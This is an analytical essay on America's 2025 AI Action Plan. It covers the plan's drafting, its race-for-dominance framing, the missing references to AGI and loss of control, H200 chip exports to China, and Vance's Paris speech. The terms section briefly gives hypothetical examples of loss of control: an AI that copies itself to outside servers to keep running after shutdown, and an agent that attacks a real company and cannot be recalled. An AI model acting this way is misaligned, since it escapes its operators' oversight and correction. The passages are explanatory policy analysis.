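# Dominance, AGI timelines and loss of control in America's AI Action Plan of 2025

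## The documents, the dates and the terms

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. It is the second Trump administration's main policy document on artificial intelligence (AI) from that year. The plan opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and it recommends what federal agencies should do to win, on subjects including power lines, chip exports, apprenticeships and deepfakes. It never uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and gives no date for it or estimate of how fast AI will advance. It also does not use the terms "superintelligence" or "loss of control", although both were common among AI researchers by then.

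### How the plan came about

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with another. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's AI order was the 59th entry in its list of 78 cancelled orders and memoranda. In the statement of purpose, Trump complained about diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but gave no reason specific to AI.

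Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, three days before he signed Executive Order 14179, which many accounts wrongly credit with the revocation. The text of the later order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already refers to Biden's order as revoked. It called for a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order and set a policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI. It also gave Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to submit an action plan. That deadline fell on 22 July, and the plan came out the next day.

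On 6 February 2025, a federal coordinating office published the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the drafting of the plan. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance gave a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris that the plan later quoted against "onerous regulation". The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) announced that comments would be open through 15 March, and a little over 10,000 arrived.

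That last figure comes from the interviewer in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a conversation with Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at OSTP. Ball says the draft was about three-quarters of the way to its final form by late April. He and his counterparts in the agencies spent the next two and a half months on wording and on winning over agency leaders.

Trump signed three companion orders on the day the plan came out. Marshall Gerstein's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's notice, lists their subjects as exports of American AI technology, faster construction of data centers, and a ban on "woke" language models in federal agencies.

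### Who wrote it, and what force it has

Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser rather than secretary of state. On release day, Ball published a post titled *America's AI Action Plan* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He credited the three officials with authorship of the plan and described his own part only as that of one member of a group.

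He was less modest once he had left, telling Statecraft, "For the vast majority of that process, I personally held the pen." In Washington, whoever holds the pen decides between agencies' conflicting edits. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dean Woodley Ball*, a speaker's biography, calls him the plan's "primary staff drafter", but speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this description probably came from him too. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*, from the trade press, credits him with "a large role". It also dates his arrival at OSTP to mid-April 2025, a month after the comment period closed. If a draft close to the final one existed by the end of April, he must have worked from ideas he brought with him, and he told Statecraft that he had done most of the research before he joined.

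Ball also controlled which parts of the plan each agency saw. He sent each one the paragraphs and recommendations that touched its work, so the clearance process was, in his words, more like 20 or 40 processes in parallel. White House offices got the whole text about a month ahead. The agencies got it only at the very end, and each approved only its own parts, so few people outside the White House had much chance to object to omissions from the plan as a whole. This makes Ball the best available witness on what the plan leaves out, though he is no longer detached. He announced his departure from government on 11 August 2025, and Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team on frontier AI policy.

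The plan's PDF has 28 pages, the figure Andrews reports in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, but that includes the cover and blank pages. The text fills 23, the figure given in *Trump's Plan for AI* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They contain 30 objectives, each with a paragraph of argument and a list of "Recommended Policy Actions". The White House (2025) counted "over 90" actions in its press release. The lists contain 103 bullet points, with 58 under innovation, 29 under infrastructure and 16 under diplomacy and security. One of the 103 appears twice, word for word.

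America's AI Action Plan recommends, for example, that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work. It also recommends that agencies with large landholdings find sites for data centers, and that the Commerce Department explore location checks on advanced chips so that officials can tell whether the chips have ended up in the wrong country.

The plan has no legal force of its own. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott, describes its contents as "nonbinding policy goals". Ball called it "more of a report" than an order, with "no 'shalls'" in it. Agencies can act on a recommendation only with powers and money that Congress has already given them. The plan also does not displace state law. White & Case's *White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy* warned business clients that they still had to obey state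 AI statutes.

The plan is a report and cannot revoke rules, although Marshall Gerstein wrote that it "revokes" several from the Biden era. Trump did revoke a Biden order on AI infrastructure the day the plan came out, but through one of the companion orders, Executive Order 14318, according to the notes to the federal code collected by Counsel Stack. The plan did carry political weight. The president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries announced it, and within weeks, Ball told Statecraft, agencies were citing it to justify projects that it did not directly call for.

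### The terms

Arguments about the plan turn on a handful of terms that people use loosely. These are the senses that matter here.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that matches people across most intellectual work | One system that drafts contracts, repairs software and designs laboratory experiments, each as well as a competent professional |
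| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field | A system that outdoes the leading mathematicians, engineers and military strategists alike; a chess program, superb at one thing, does not qualify |
| Loss of control | An AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it | A program copies itself to outside servers and keeps working after its operators shut down the original |
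| Misuse | Harm that people cause with AI as their tool | A terrorist uses a model to help synthesize a pathogen |
| Frontier AI | The most capable general-purpose models at a given time | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, in 2020, but not in 2023 |
| Timeline claim | A statement of when, or how probably by when, a level of AI capability will arrive | "There is an even chance of AGI by 2035" |

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must match a typical office worker or the top experts in every field, and on whether it must do physical work as well as work at a computer. The same forecaster can honestly give dates many years apart for two of these definitions, so a date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. "Superintelligence" is now ambiguous too. Since a presidential order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies have had to call all AI "Super Intelligence", with capitals,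 including systems that no researcher would call superintelligent.

Misuse and loss of control differ in whether the operator intends the harm. A hacker who directs an AI agent to break into a power company is misusing it, however much of the work the agent does alone. It is loss of control if the operator wanted a routine security test but the agent attacked a real company and could not be recalled. A government can counter misuse by screening customers, restricting access and prosecuting offenders. These measures don't help when a system's own lawful operator cannot stop it, which calls for research into how models work and reliable ways to shut them down.

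Officials find "frontier AI" the easiest term in the table to use because it doesn't commit them to any view of the future. Some model is always the most capable, so an official can order tests of frontier models year after year without taking a position on whether AGI is near.

Federal law made none of these distinctions when the White House wrote the plan. Trump's January order uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people set. That definition would include both a spam filter and an AGI.

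### Why a date for AGI could change policy

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the plan's steps were for the "coming 1-3 years". Officials with that horizon can reasonably ignore AGI if it is thirty years away. If it has a real chance of arriving within that window or shortly after, much of what they recommend may take effect too late. Apprenticeships for electricians take years. The plan also calls for research into why a model gives the answers it gives, which may take even longer and is not guaranteed to succeed.

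Officials need at least a rough estimate of when AGI will arrive, though not a firm date, to decide how much to spend on making powerful systems controllable. Suppose a forecaster puts a 10 percent chance on AGI within three years and a 50 percent chance within fifteen, and a program to make such systems controllable takes five years. The chance that AGI arrives before the program finishes is then between 10 and 50 percent. That range is wide, but officials can use it to consider whether finishing in three years would be worth the extra money.

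The order of the risks changes as well. With AGI far off, the pressing dangers come from people with somewhat better tools: fraud, cyberattacks, forged evidence in court. With AGI close, sudden displacement of office workers and loss of control move up the list, because both grow with the length and difficulty of the tasks that a system can carry out alone. (Loss of control does not strictly require AGI. A narrower system with enough access to computers could get away from its operators too.)

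The value of a lead in the AI race also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is near and can do AI research, a country whose models are six months ahead may use its first AGI systems to build better ones sooner, widening the lead until rivals cannot close it. If progress stays gradual and rivals copy each advance within a year, the same lead brings some export contracts and a period of military advantage, and the country that uses AI most widely may gain more than the one that invents it first. Both scenarios are conjecture, but a government that spends heavily to stay six months ahead is implicitly betting on one of them.

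The arrival date of AGI matters much less for measures that are useful on any timetable, and these make up a good part of the plan. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA should screen their customers whether AGI is three years away or forty, and better methods of testing AI models are useful in either case.

### The missing words

The terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence", "loss of control" and "existential" do not appear in the plan. Readers can confirm this by searching the PDF. The search for "AGI" should be case-sensitive, because the same letters occur in words such as "leveraging". Some programs miss phrases that break across two lines, so it is safer to search for "general intelligence" and "loss" as well as the longer phrases.

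A full check covers the opening quotation from Trump, the table of contents, the introduction, all 30 objectives with their recommended actions, and the 30 footnotes. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial plain-text copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that is easier to search. It starts at the first pillar and may lack the footnotes, so it cannot replace the PDF. The government's web version, also called *America's AI Action Plan*, has only a short introduction and the headings, and the five terms do not appear there either.

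Some related terms, such as "human-level" and "catastrophic", are also missing, but others appear. America's AI Action Plan promises to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" and asks the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to lead work on "AI control systems". A search for only the five terms would miss both passages.

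## How the orders and the Action Plan define the race

Trump set the plan's goal six months before it came out, when Executive Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order uses the word "dominance" only once. Elsewhere it refers to "leadership" or being the "global leader", which are weaker claims because a leader can have rivals close behind. The order defines none of these words, and it mentions neither a race nor China.

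The January order's phrase "sustain and enhance" implies that the United States already has dominance. The White House opened the plan by saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance", which implies that it still has to win it. Three sentences later, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio describe the January order as a call to "retain dominance in this global race", although the order does not mention a race. Trump combines the two ideas in the plan's epigraph, where he wants the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He is referring to transformative technologies in general, with AI as his example. The introduction ends by calling the aim the president's "vision of global AI dominance" and the plan "our roadmap to victory".

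The Action Plan describes the United States as ahead or behind depending on the policy under discussion. The chapter on exports calls the country the "global leader" in data centers, computing hardware and models, and says it should turn that advantage into a lasting alliance. The chapter on energy says that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid, and that the "path to AI dominance" depends on reversing this. These claims can both be true, since a country can lead in models and lag in power plants. But the plan has no overall measure by which an official could judge whether the race is going well.

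The introduction doesn't name the rival either, referring instead to "competitors". The word "China" appears only twice in the whole document, once about censorship in Chinese models and once about the grid.

### How often the words occur

The table counts every use of "race", "dominance" and "win" in the plan's PDF, including the cover and footnotes, along with other forms of these words, such as "raced", "won" and "winning". The words were counted by reading the text, because a computer search for "race" also finds "embrace", and a search for "win" also finds "growing".

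| Part of the plan | race | dominance | win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover, epigraph and introduction | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Pillar I, innovation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pillar II, infrastructure | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Pillar III, diplomacy and security | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Even these small totals overstate how often the slogan appears. One use of "race" refers to the space race, two are verbs, and two of the eight uses of "dominance" are in the name of the National Energy Dominance Council. Seventeen of the 24 uses come before the first pillar. Only one of the 103 recommended actions, an energy strategy that would help in "winning the AI race", contains any of the three words. The chapter on foreign rivals, where a reader would most expect them, uses "competition" and "adversaries" instead. The race gives the plan its title and opening argument, but agencies could carry out nearly every recommendation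 without believing in the race.

### The theory of winning

In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio explain how a country wins: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". They add that this country will also reap broad economic and military benefits. They do not define "ecosystem". The nearest thing to a definition is the third pillar's list of what America should export as its AI technology stack: hardware, models, software, applications and standards.

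The reasoning in between has to come from the rest of the plan. Roughly, American companies build the best systems and enough data centers to run them, and businesses and governments at home and abroad adopt the systems. Suppose a developing country fills its first large data center with American chips and runs American models on them. Its programmers learn the American tools and its companies write software that works only with those tools, so replacing the supplier after five years would mean retraining the programmers and rewriting the software. When its regulators write technical rules, they will probably describe the equipment already there. If this happens in enough countries, the American approach becomes the standard, even if no international body has voted for it.

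The same reasoning applies to a rival, which makes this a theory of a race. The White House warned that it would be an "unforced error" for the United States not to meet foreign demand, because other countries would turn to its rivals and come to depend on them.

Setting the standards brings economic benefits because companies that supply the standard equipment also sell the upgrades, cloud services and repairs. The military benefits are less clear. The plan ties military strength to the armed forces' own use of AI and to control over advanced chips, and a country could have both without setting anyone's standards. A supplier might gain the power to cut off or spy on its customers, which was the American worry about the Chinese company Huawei's telephone networks. The plan hints at this worry when it warns against allies' dependence on "foreign adversary technology", but it never says that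 the United States would want the same power.

Each pillar supplies part of this chain. The first says that America must have the most powerful AI systems and lead in applying them. It says slow adoption, especially in large organizations, is what holds AI back, and recommends trial programs and training to speed it up. It applies the same theory to open models, which anyone may download and modify, arguing that they "could become global standards" in parts of business and research and "for that reason" have geostrategic value.

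The second pillar covers physical infrastructure, and its companion order is the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order's stated purpose is to "vault the United States further into the lead" in technologies essential to security and prosperity, which again implies that the country is already ahead. According to the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the Commerce Department is to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects. Data centers qualify if they add more than 100 megawatts of demand, about what 80,000 American homes use on average. Chip factories, networking equipment and power projects can also qualify.

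The Action Plan's third pillar calls for exporting the American AI stack, and its companion order states more plainly than the plan does that adoption abroad is a means to dominance. In the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), Trump wrote that the United States must not only lead in developing frontier AI but also see its technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide, to "secure our continued technological dominance".

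The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program. Groups of companies would then propose complete packages of chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as farming or health care. Each proposal must name its target countries, explain who will build, own and run the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. The winners get priority access to government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. They must still obey American export controls, including the restrictions on China.

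### Where the finish line is

Advocates of a race to AGI, by contrast, expect the winning country to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. They expect the lead to keep growing because AI systems would take over AI research. In its 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

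That race has a finish line, though people would argue about where it lies. Second place may be worth very little, so it makes sense to spend almost anything to finish a few months sooner, and to care less about whether hospitals and farms are using last year's models.

The ecosystem race has no finish line. A country can hold 70 percent of a market one year and 55 percent a few years later, and second place still brings exports, jobs and a say in the standards. The plan is consistent with this view of the race, since it calls for ongoing monitoring. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are to keep comparing how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI for national security. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is to assess American and adversary systems, the spread of foreign ones and "the state of international AI competition".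 The plan does not say what any agency should do once America has won.

A few passages would also fit a race to AGI, and an official who privately expected AGI soon could have written them. The plan calls for the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, and for America to remain the "leading pioneer" of breakthroughs that could transform AI as large language models did. But these passages contain no threshold or date, and Sacks, for one, publicly doubted that any laboratory would pull away from the rest in a sudden takeoff.

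The Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race, holding that America and its allies must win it "just like we won the space race". The space race had a finish line. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had been winning, with the first satellite and the first human in orbit, and Kennedy chose a goal distant enough for the United States to catch up. Apollo 11 met that goal in July 1969, leaving no doubt about who had won. The government cut the space budget once the goal was met, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972.

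The space race looks more like a race to AGI, in which one side performs a single feat first, than a race to build an ecosystem that must keep growing to keep its place. The Moon landing was also a government program that brought mainly prestige, whereas the plan relies on private companies and expects them to profit.

Satellite navigation is a better comparison for the plan's purposes. The American military opened its Global Positioning System (GPS) to civilians, and manufacturers around the world built receivers for it. The United States gained business and influence, though there was no single moment when it won. GPS had the largest ecosystem and set the first standard, but Russia, China and the European Union disliked depending on it and paid to build their own systems. Ordinary phones now use several of these systems at once.

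### Chips for China

Export policy on AI chips shows which race American officials thought they were in, because the two theories imply different policies. If the first country to reach AGI wins, computing power is the key resource, and every capable chip sold to China helps it get there sooner. On this theory, the government should refuse to sell China any chip that is good for training large models, stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad, and accept the lost revenue and the annoyance of allies.

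The ecosystem theory favors selling chips as widely as possible, because a data center filled with chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker, is one less customer for Huawei. The theory supports arguments both for and against selling to China. Selling there keeps Chinese programmers on American tools and deprives Chinese chipmakers of customers, but it also helps Chinese companies build models and cloud services that compete with American ones in other countries. The plan doesn't discuss which effect is larger.

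The Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, recommends strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". Agencies should consider using location checks to keep chips out of countries of concern, watch for diversion through third countries, and extend controls to the components of chipmaking machines, many of which were uncontrolled at the time. Allies that sell what the United States withholds might face secondary tariffs. The plan does not specify how powerful a chip must be for these rules to apply.

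In December 2025, Trump answered that question more generously than the plan suggested he would. He announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, under conditions that "allow for continued strong National Security", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The H200 came out in 2024 and belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, since followed by Blackwell and Rubin, but it was hardly obsolete. Asianet Newsable cites a count by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI computing clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips that month.

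The reported reasons for allowing H200 sales to China came from the ecosystem theory. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer designs could slow China's effort to develop its own chips without giving up the American lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, made a similar argument after his department issued the formal rule in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) quotes him as saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

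The January rule replaced the department's presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. It limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, and required independent testing in the United States and checks on buyers. The chips were also subject to a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. These terms compromise between the two theories, since China gets good chips but the American side is supposed to get at least twice as many. Chinese buyers may also have influenced the terms. Nvidia's top lawyer told House members that the company had sought comments on the draft from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed their position on to the government, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It is unclear whether the department changed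 anything as a result.

Hardly any sales followed. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that Nvidia had delivered nothing because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from their own government. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes the licenses that Commerce granted for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

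Deliveries picked up in the autumn, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that the executive did not explain why. Financial Express, drawing on Reuters, reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

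The day before Nvidia's announcement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on renting chips over the internet, a practice the plan never mentioned. Renting lets a Chinese company train a model in, for example, a Malaysian data center without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, a tiny number for frontier training.

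This protection makes it harder to spread the American ecosystem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. Indonesia and Brazil, both large developing economies, are natural customers for the American stack. In its announcement, BIS (2026) promised both to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to keep sensitive technology from being used against the United States, but did not suggest that the two aims might conflict.

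The rule took effect on 19 November, but parts of the administration may not have wanted it. BIS stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split between agencies. Trump himself said during his trip to Asia that month that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

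Congress has moved toward denying China chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren summed them up as sending China no chips and no chipmaking equipment, and tagging exported chips so that officials can tell where they go. Tagging is close to the plan's recommendation on location checks. None of the three bills was law yet, though Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had helped strip a milder measure from that year's defense bill.

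Neither theory explains this record by itself. Trump's decision in December 2025 followed a meeting with Xi Jinping, months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the offer of a 25 percent cut for the Treasury, any of which might have been enough. The tightening a year later came during a scandal in which Huang briefly lost his job. But a government that expected AGI soon, and expected whoever reached it first to win outright, would have had no reason to approve nearly 900,000 capable chips for its rival. Whatever individual officials believed, the administration was not acting on that expectation in the first half of 2026.

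### What China is after

China's published policy includes goals for both innovation and adoption, but mostly emphasizes adoption. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, released a month after the American plan, called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These adoption goals would be familiar to an American official who believed in the ecosystem theory.

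Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing "artificial general intelligence", as official translations put it, although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. Some company leaders have been more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing it was Alibaba's first objective. Chinese companies may therefore be racing for AGI while the state that regulates them is mainly pursuing adoption. Similarly, American companies are pursuing AGI, but the Action Plan doesn't make it a goal.

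Beijing's handling of the H200 is more telling than any of these statements, because China gave something up by refusing the chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese regulators considered making companies that wanted American chips prove they were also investing in Chinese ones, and Engadget mentions a fear of hidden vulnerabilities. If Beijing believed it was a few years from a decisive finish, it would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in warehouses to protect its domestic chipmakers. The decision makes more sense if it expects a long contest, accepts the American theory of ecosystems, and wants to avoid depending on the American one.

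This inference has limits, because Chinese developers had other sources of computing power. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models which suggest that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Tencent also wanted the computing power, even if the Chinese government was in less of a hurry. When the rule on rented chips came out, the company's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China".

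### Whether race talk brings about the race

If China is not racing to build AGI, American talk of a race might persuade it to start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has made this argument for years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which he wrote with Stephen Cave, separates the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. It argues that rhetoric alone can create a climate of fear that makes it harder to deliberate or cooperate, and can also set off a real race. A real race then tempts developers to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that the United States and China are racing for AGI or superintelligence. He found little evidence that China's leaders were seeking a decisive advantage through either, and warned that American policy based on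 the claim could make it true.

Scholars of arms races have long described this mechanism. American officials say the United States must dominate AI, and they restrict exports to make sure it does. Chinese officials can't verify what the Americans would do with dominance, so they assume the worst and spend more. The Americans then take that spending as proof that they were right. Both sides can escalate this way even if neither lies or wants a conflict.

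Some evidence shows that policy can provoke a rival. Chinese companies stepped up their work on homegrown AI chips after the first American restrictions in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware, and Huawei's processors improved enough for officials in Washington to reconsider the restrictions. But the companies were responding to controls, and they began almost three years before the plan announced a race, so their response doesn't show that words can have the same effect.

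The reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. China set its goal of AI leadership eight years before the Action Plan. Its military is interested in the same chips as its internet companies, and The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 while on an American blacklist. The summit in Shenzhen a few weeks later was close to a natural test, because the rhetoric was warm. Xi hugged Trump at the airport and Trump called him a friend, but that same week the rule on rented chips took effect and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, as saying that the meeting would not change America's choice "to engage in strategic competition with China".

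However, the reply is a defense only of rivalry, which is different from a race. Two countries can compete for decades over markets, chips and influence without either believing that one of them is about to win for good, and they can make agreements along the way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that race talk has already made cooperation impossible.

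Ó hÉigeartaigh also mainly criticizes a kind of race that the Action Plan doesn't describe. The plan's ecosystem race gives China no reason to fear a sudden and permanent defeat, at least if Chinese officials read past the title and the epigraph, which demands "unchallenged" dominance. His argument applies best to the plan's effects at home, where race talk makes caution look like falling behind whether or not anyone in Beijing has read the plan. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House justified the order by repeating January's policy of sustaining and enhancing US global AI dominance, with the added condition that this be done "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

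## How Vice President Vance's Paris speech treated AI safety

Vice President JD Vance presented caution as a way to lose the AI race in a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, five months before the Action Plan came out. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. It was his first major policy speech since taking office, according to *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

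The summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. President Emmanuel Macron hosted it with Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. Modi spoke moments before Vance and called for collective efforts on governance to "address risks and build trust", according to Hallam (2025) in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Vance spoke for about 15 minutes and left before the next speaker, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, began.

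### The order of the argument

In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), Vance announced four points. He said American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and the United States would be other countries' partner of choice. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also said that AI must stay free from ideological bias and that it should create jobs for American workers.

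Vance then argued for these points in roughly that order. He said America already had every part of the AI stack and would build the most powerful systems at home, on American chips. Other countries could join in if their rules did not strangle the technology. His examples of bad rules were two European laws. The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR is a privacy law that he said had led some small firms to block European users. He then discussed the shortage of reliable power, the motives of companies that ask for regulation, political bias in AI products, and authoritarian governments that sell cheap technology. He ended by talking about workers and telling a story about a sword.

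### Five uses of the word "safety"

Vance used the word "safety" five times and never defined it. At the start he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", which he said was the title of an earlier conference. He meant the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which included a session on losing control of frontier AI. He therefore set loss of control aside with the rest of the Bletchley agenda, without mentioning it by name.

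Vance's "hand-wringing" line came at the end of the passage on energy, where he contrasted worry about safety with building power plants and chip factories. He didn't name a particular risk there. The contrast assumes that safety work and construction compete, which is doubtful because the engineers who build gas turbines would not otherwise be testing language models.

Vance used "safety" twice more when complaining about companies that ask for "safety regulations", which could mean rules about anything from faulty products to rogue systems. The specific harms he described were mostly about speech. He wanted the internet to be "a safe place" for children, but objected to governments keeping adults from reading what officials consider misinformation. He also mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

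That last example is closer to what safety researchers worry about than Vance acknowledged. He was probably thinking of Google's Gemini, which produced such pictures in February 2024. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, and later said it had not meant the tuning to apply to historical figures. Vance was right that a social agenda was involved, but the episode was also a small case of a system doing something its developers did not want.

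Vance took misuse seriously, though he didn't call it a safety issue. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that his administration would block such efforts, "full stop". It would also protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse".

He treats danger the same way in his closing story. The day before, his hosts had let him hold a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He then described AI as one of the things that "could be conceived of as dangerous". The comparison describes misuse well but does not cover loss of control, because a sword does nothing on its own.

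Right after the story, Vance added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters". He ranked safety below opportunity without denying that the risks exist. He did not say which concerns he would keep or who in the government should deal with them.

Vance did not mention or allude to loss of control in the speech. He used the word "control" only once, about large companies that might want to "censor or control users' thoughts". Others at the summit did raise the risk of losing control of AI. Adamson and Madhani quote Admiral Pierre Vandier, a NATO commander, as saying that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything". Shortly before the summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts had published the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which assessed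 loss of control among other risks. They found broad agreement that existing systems could not cause it, but wide disagreement about how likely it was within the next several years.

### Who asks for safety rules

Vance gave a reason for distrusting calls for safety regulation, saying that the people who demand it most aggressively are "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, officials should consider whether those rules would serve the public or the incumbent.

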